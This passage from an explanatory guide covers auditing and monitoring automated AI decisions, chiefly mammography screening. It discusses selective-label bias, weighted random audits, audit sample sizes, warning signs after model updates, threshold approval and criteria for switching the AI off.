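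A limited launch is the first step that shows how people behave when the AI's answers affect real decisions. It may be too small to detect rare harms. The MASAI trial, for example, needed more than 100,000 women to rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. Reviewers may also be more careful in the first few weeks than a year later.

### Errors that leave no trace

When people review only flagged cases, the organization doesn't learn the correct answers for the rest. Researchers call this problem selective labels or, in medicine, verification bias. For example, if a clinic gives follow-up tests only to women the AI flags, it will find no cancers among the others until symptoms appear, and until then the AI will seem to have missed none. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the medical research on this problem back to 1983.

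The payments company Stripe used software that blocked suspicious payments, so nobody could tell afterward which ones had been honest. Manapat's *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models* recommends adding randomness, for instance by letting through a few payments that the software would normally block. A clinic can't ignore suspicious mammograms at random, but it can have people read a random share of those the AI cleared. Lawyers do the same when they sample discarded documents.

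The share of cases people check can vary between groups as long as the organization adjusts for it when estimating errors. Suppose the AI decides 9,000 cases with high confidence and 1,000 near the threshold. People check 2% of the first group and find two errors, then check 20% of the second and find 12. Each error found in the first group represents 50 and each in the second represents five, so the estimate is 100 + 60 = 160 errors, or 1.6% of all cases. Without this adjustment, the 14 errors in 380 checks would give an error rate of 3.7%, and most of the errors would seem to be near the threshold.

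If a group's sample contains no errors, the organization should not assume that the group's error rate is zero. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on auditing labels assigned by AI, uses the rule of three instead. Assuming zero would make the paper's formula for allocating checks assign too few to groups whose error rates are unknown.

Another method uses the AI's confidence to choose which answers people check, so that the overall error rate stays at a target. In *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), error rates on four labeling tasks generally stayed close to the target, even though the method doesn't require calibrated confidence scores. The most efficient version was less reliable on one set of photographs.

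Known outcomes can also mislead when people act on the AI's predictions. If a model predicts that a patient will get worse and doctors prevent the decline, the prediction may later count as a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review by El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), cites research in which such feedback made successful models appear to deteriorate. Only 18 studies met the review's criteria, so there is little direct evidence on how best to monitor medical AI in use.

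### How many cases to audit

Suppose an organization accepts a 1% error rate among automated cases and wants to know if the rate has doubled. In a random sample of 1,000 cases, it should expect about 10 errors at the acceptable rate and 20 at the doubled rate. If it investigates whenever it finds 16 or more, it will raise a false alarm about 5% of the time and catch the doubled rate about 85% of the time. With a sample of 200, a rule with a similar false alarm rate would catch the doubled rate only 37% of the time.

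For an acceptable rate $p_0$ and a worrying rate $p_1$, the sample needed is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.64\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 1.04\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

which gives about 950 here. Checking 1,000 cases takes about eight hours for posts at 30 seconds each, 16 hours for mammograms at 59 seconds, and 167 hours for loan applications at ten minutes.

Detecting a change in the error rate requires a larger sample when errors are rarer. To detect a doubling, the sample should be large enough to contain about ten errors at the acceptable rate. In the invented queue, 20 of the filter's 8,840 discards are wrong, or 0.23%, so the audit would need about 4,400 cases, half of the discards. A small organization may have to combine several months of audits and accept that it will notice a doubling late.

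Auditors make mistakes too. If they wrongly reject 1% of the AI's correct answers, a true error rate of 1% will look like 2%. A second person should check every apparent error, which adds only about 10 to 20 cases per 1,000. The auditors should also judge each case before they see the AI's answer.

### Warning signs

Audits are slow, so an organization also needs signals it can check every day or week:

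| Sign | Possible causes | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Rising escalations | Harder cases, or a shift in the AI's scores | Compare recent scores and cases with earlier ones |
| Falling overrides | A better AI, or less careful reviewers | Plant test cases |
| Growing queues | More flags, slower reviews or too few staff | Add reviewers or reduce intake before shortening reviews |
| Changed inputs | New equipment, forms, file formats or slang | Compare scores before and after, and audit more cases |
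| New model version | An update by the vendor | Run both versions on the same cases |
| Gaps between groups | Poor training data, or a threshold that suits only some cases | Audit the affected group and consider removing it from automation |

An AI system's inputs can change even when the system itself does not. In the Scottish replay, the AI flagged 8% to 13% of women each month until the screening service updated the software on its X-ray machines, after which it flagged 24% to 39%. The first human reader's rate stayed between about 3% and 8%, so the readers would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The machines received the update at different times, and the jump became clear when the researchers plotted each machine separately. The vendor then set a separate threshold for each version of the machine software.

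A better model can also disrupt a workflow. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran two versions of one screening AI on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. But 11 of the cancers that had received the highest score from the older version scored lower with the newer one. A service that automatically cleared only the examinations with the lowest score would have cleared 9.0% of all examinations with the newer version, down from 12.2%, leaving its staff more to read.

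Totals can hide such changes. The old version gave the highest score to 90 of 200 interval cancers and the new one gave it to 89, but 23 cancers had gained the highest score and 24 had lost it. An organization should treat an update as a new AI, run it on past cases, and have people examine the cases on which the versions disagree. *Monitoring AI software updates in mammography* describes a quicker check with the test sets that British screening staff already use to measure their own performance. But those sets contain unusually many cancers, so they can't be used to predict how many women a service will call back.

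### Changing the threshold or switching the AI off

The named manager who owns the threshold should approve every change, preferably with a second person who understands the data. A shift supervisor shouldn't be able to adjust it to shorten a queue, because that could move errors into cases nobody reviews. The vendor can propose a new threshold but should not introduce it without approval. Hospitals may need outside help to choose one. In the Scottish replay, the vendor used data from 16,204 screenings, including 200 women with confirmed cancer. The researchers warn that many centers would lack the expertise or struggle to gather enough data.

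The manager can set limits before launch, as the London researchers did, so that nobody has to negotiate them during a crisis. Each change to a limit should start a new monitoring period, with the old value, the new value and the reason recorded.

Any reviewer should be able to request a pause, and the organization should return to the old process if:

- cases fail to reach the AI, or its answers fail to reach reviewers;
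- an audit finds more errors than the agreed limit and the cause is unknown;
- reviewers can no longer give each case the time it needs;
- one group has a high error rate that a new threshold doesn't fix, in which case the AI can continue with the others.

Switching off an AI works only if enough trained people remain to take over its work. If an AI has replaced the second reader for 1,000 mammograms a day, switching it off adds about 16 hours of reading a day. A screening service needs some of this reading capacity anyway, for the examinations the AI can't process.

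Switching off the AI doesn't correct the decisions it has already made. The organization should recheck the cases automated since the last satisfactory audit, starting with those where an error would do the most harm and can still be corrected. Once the fault is repaired, the AI should complete another shadow run before it resumes work.
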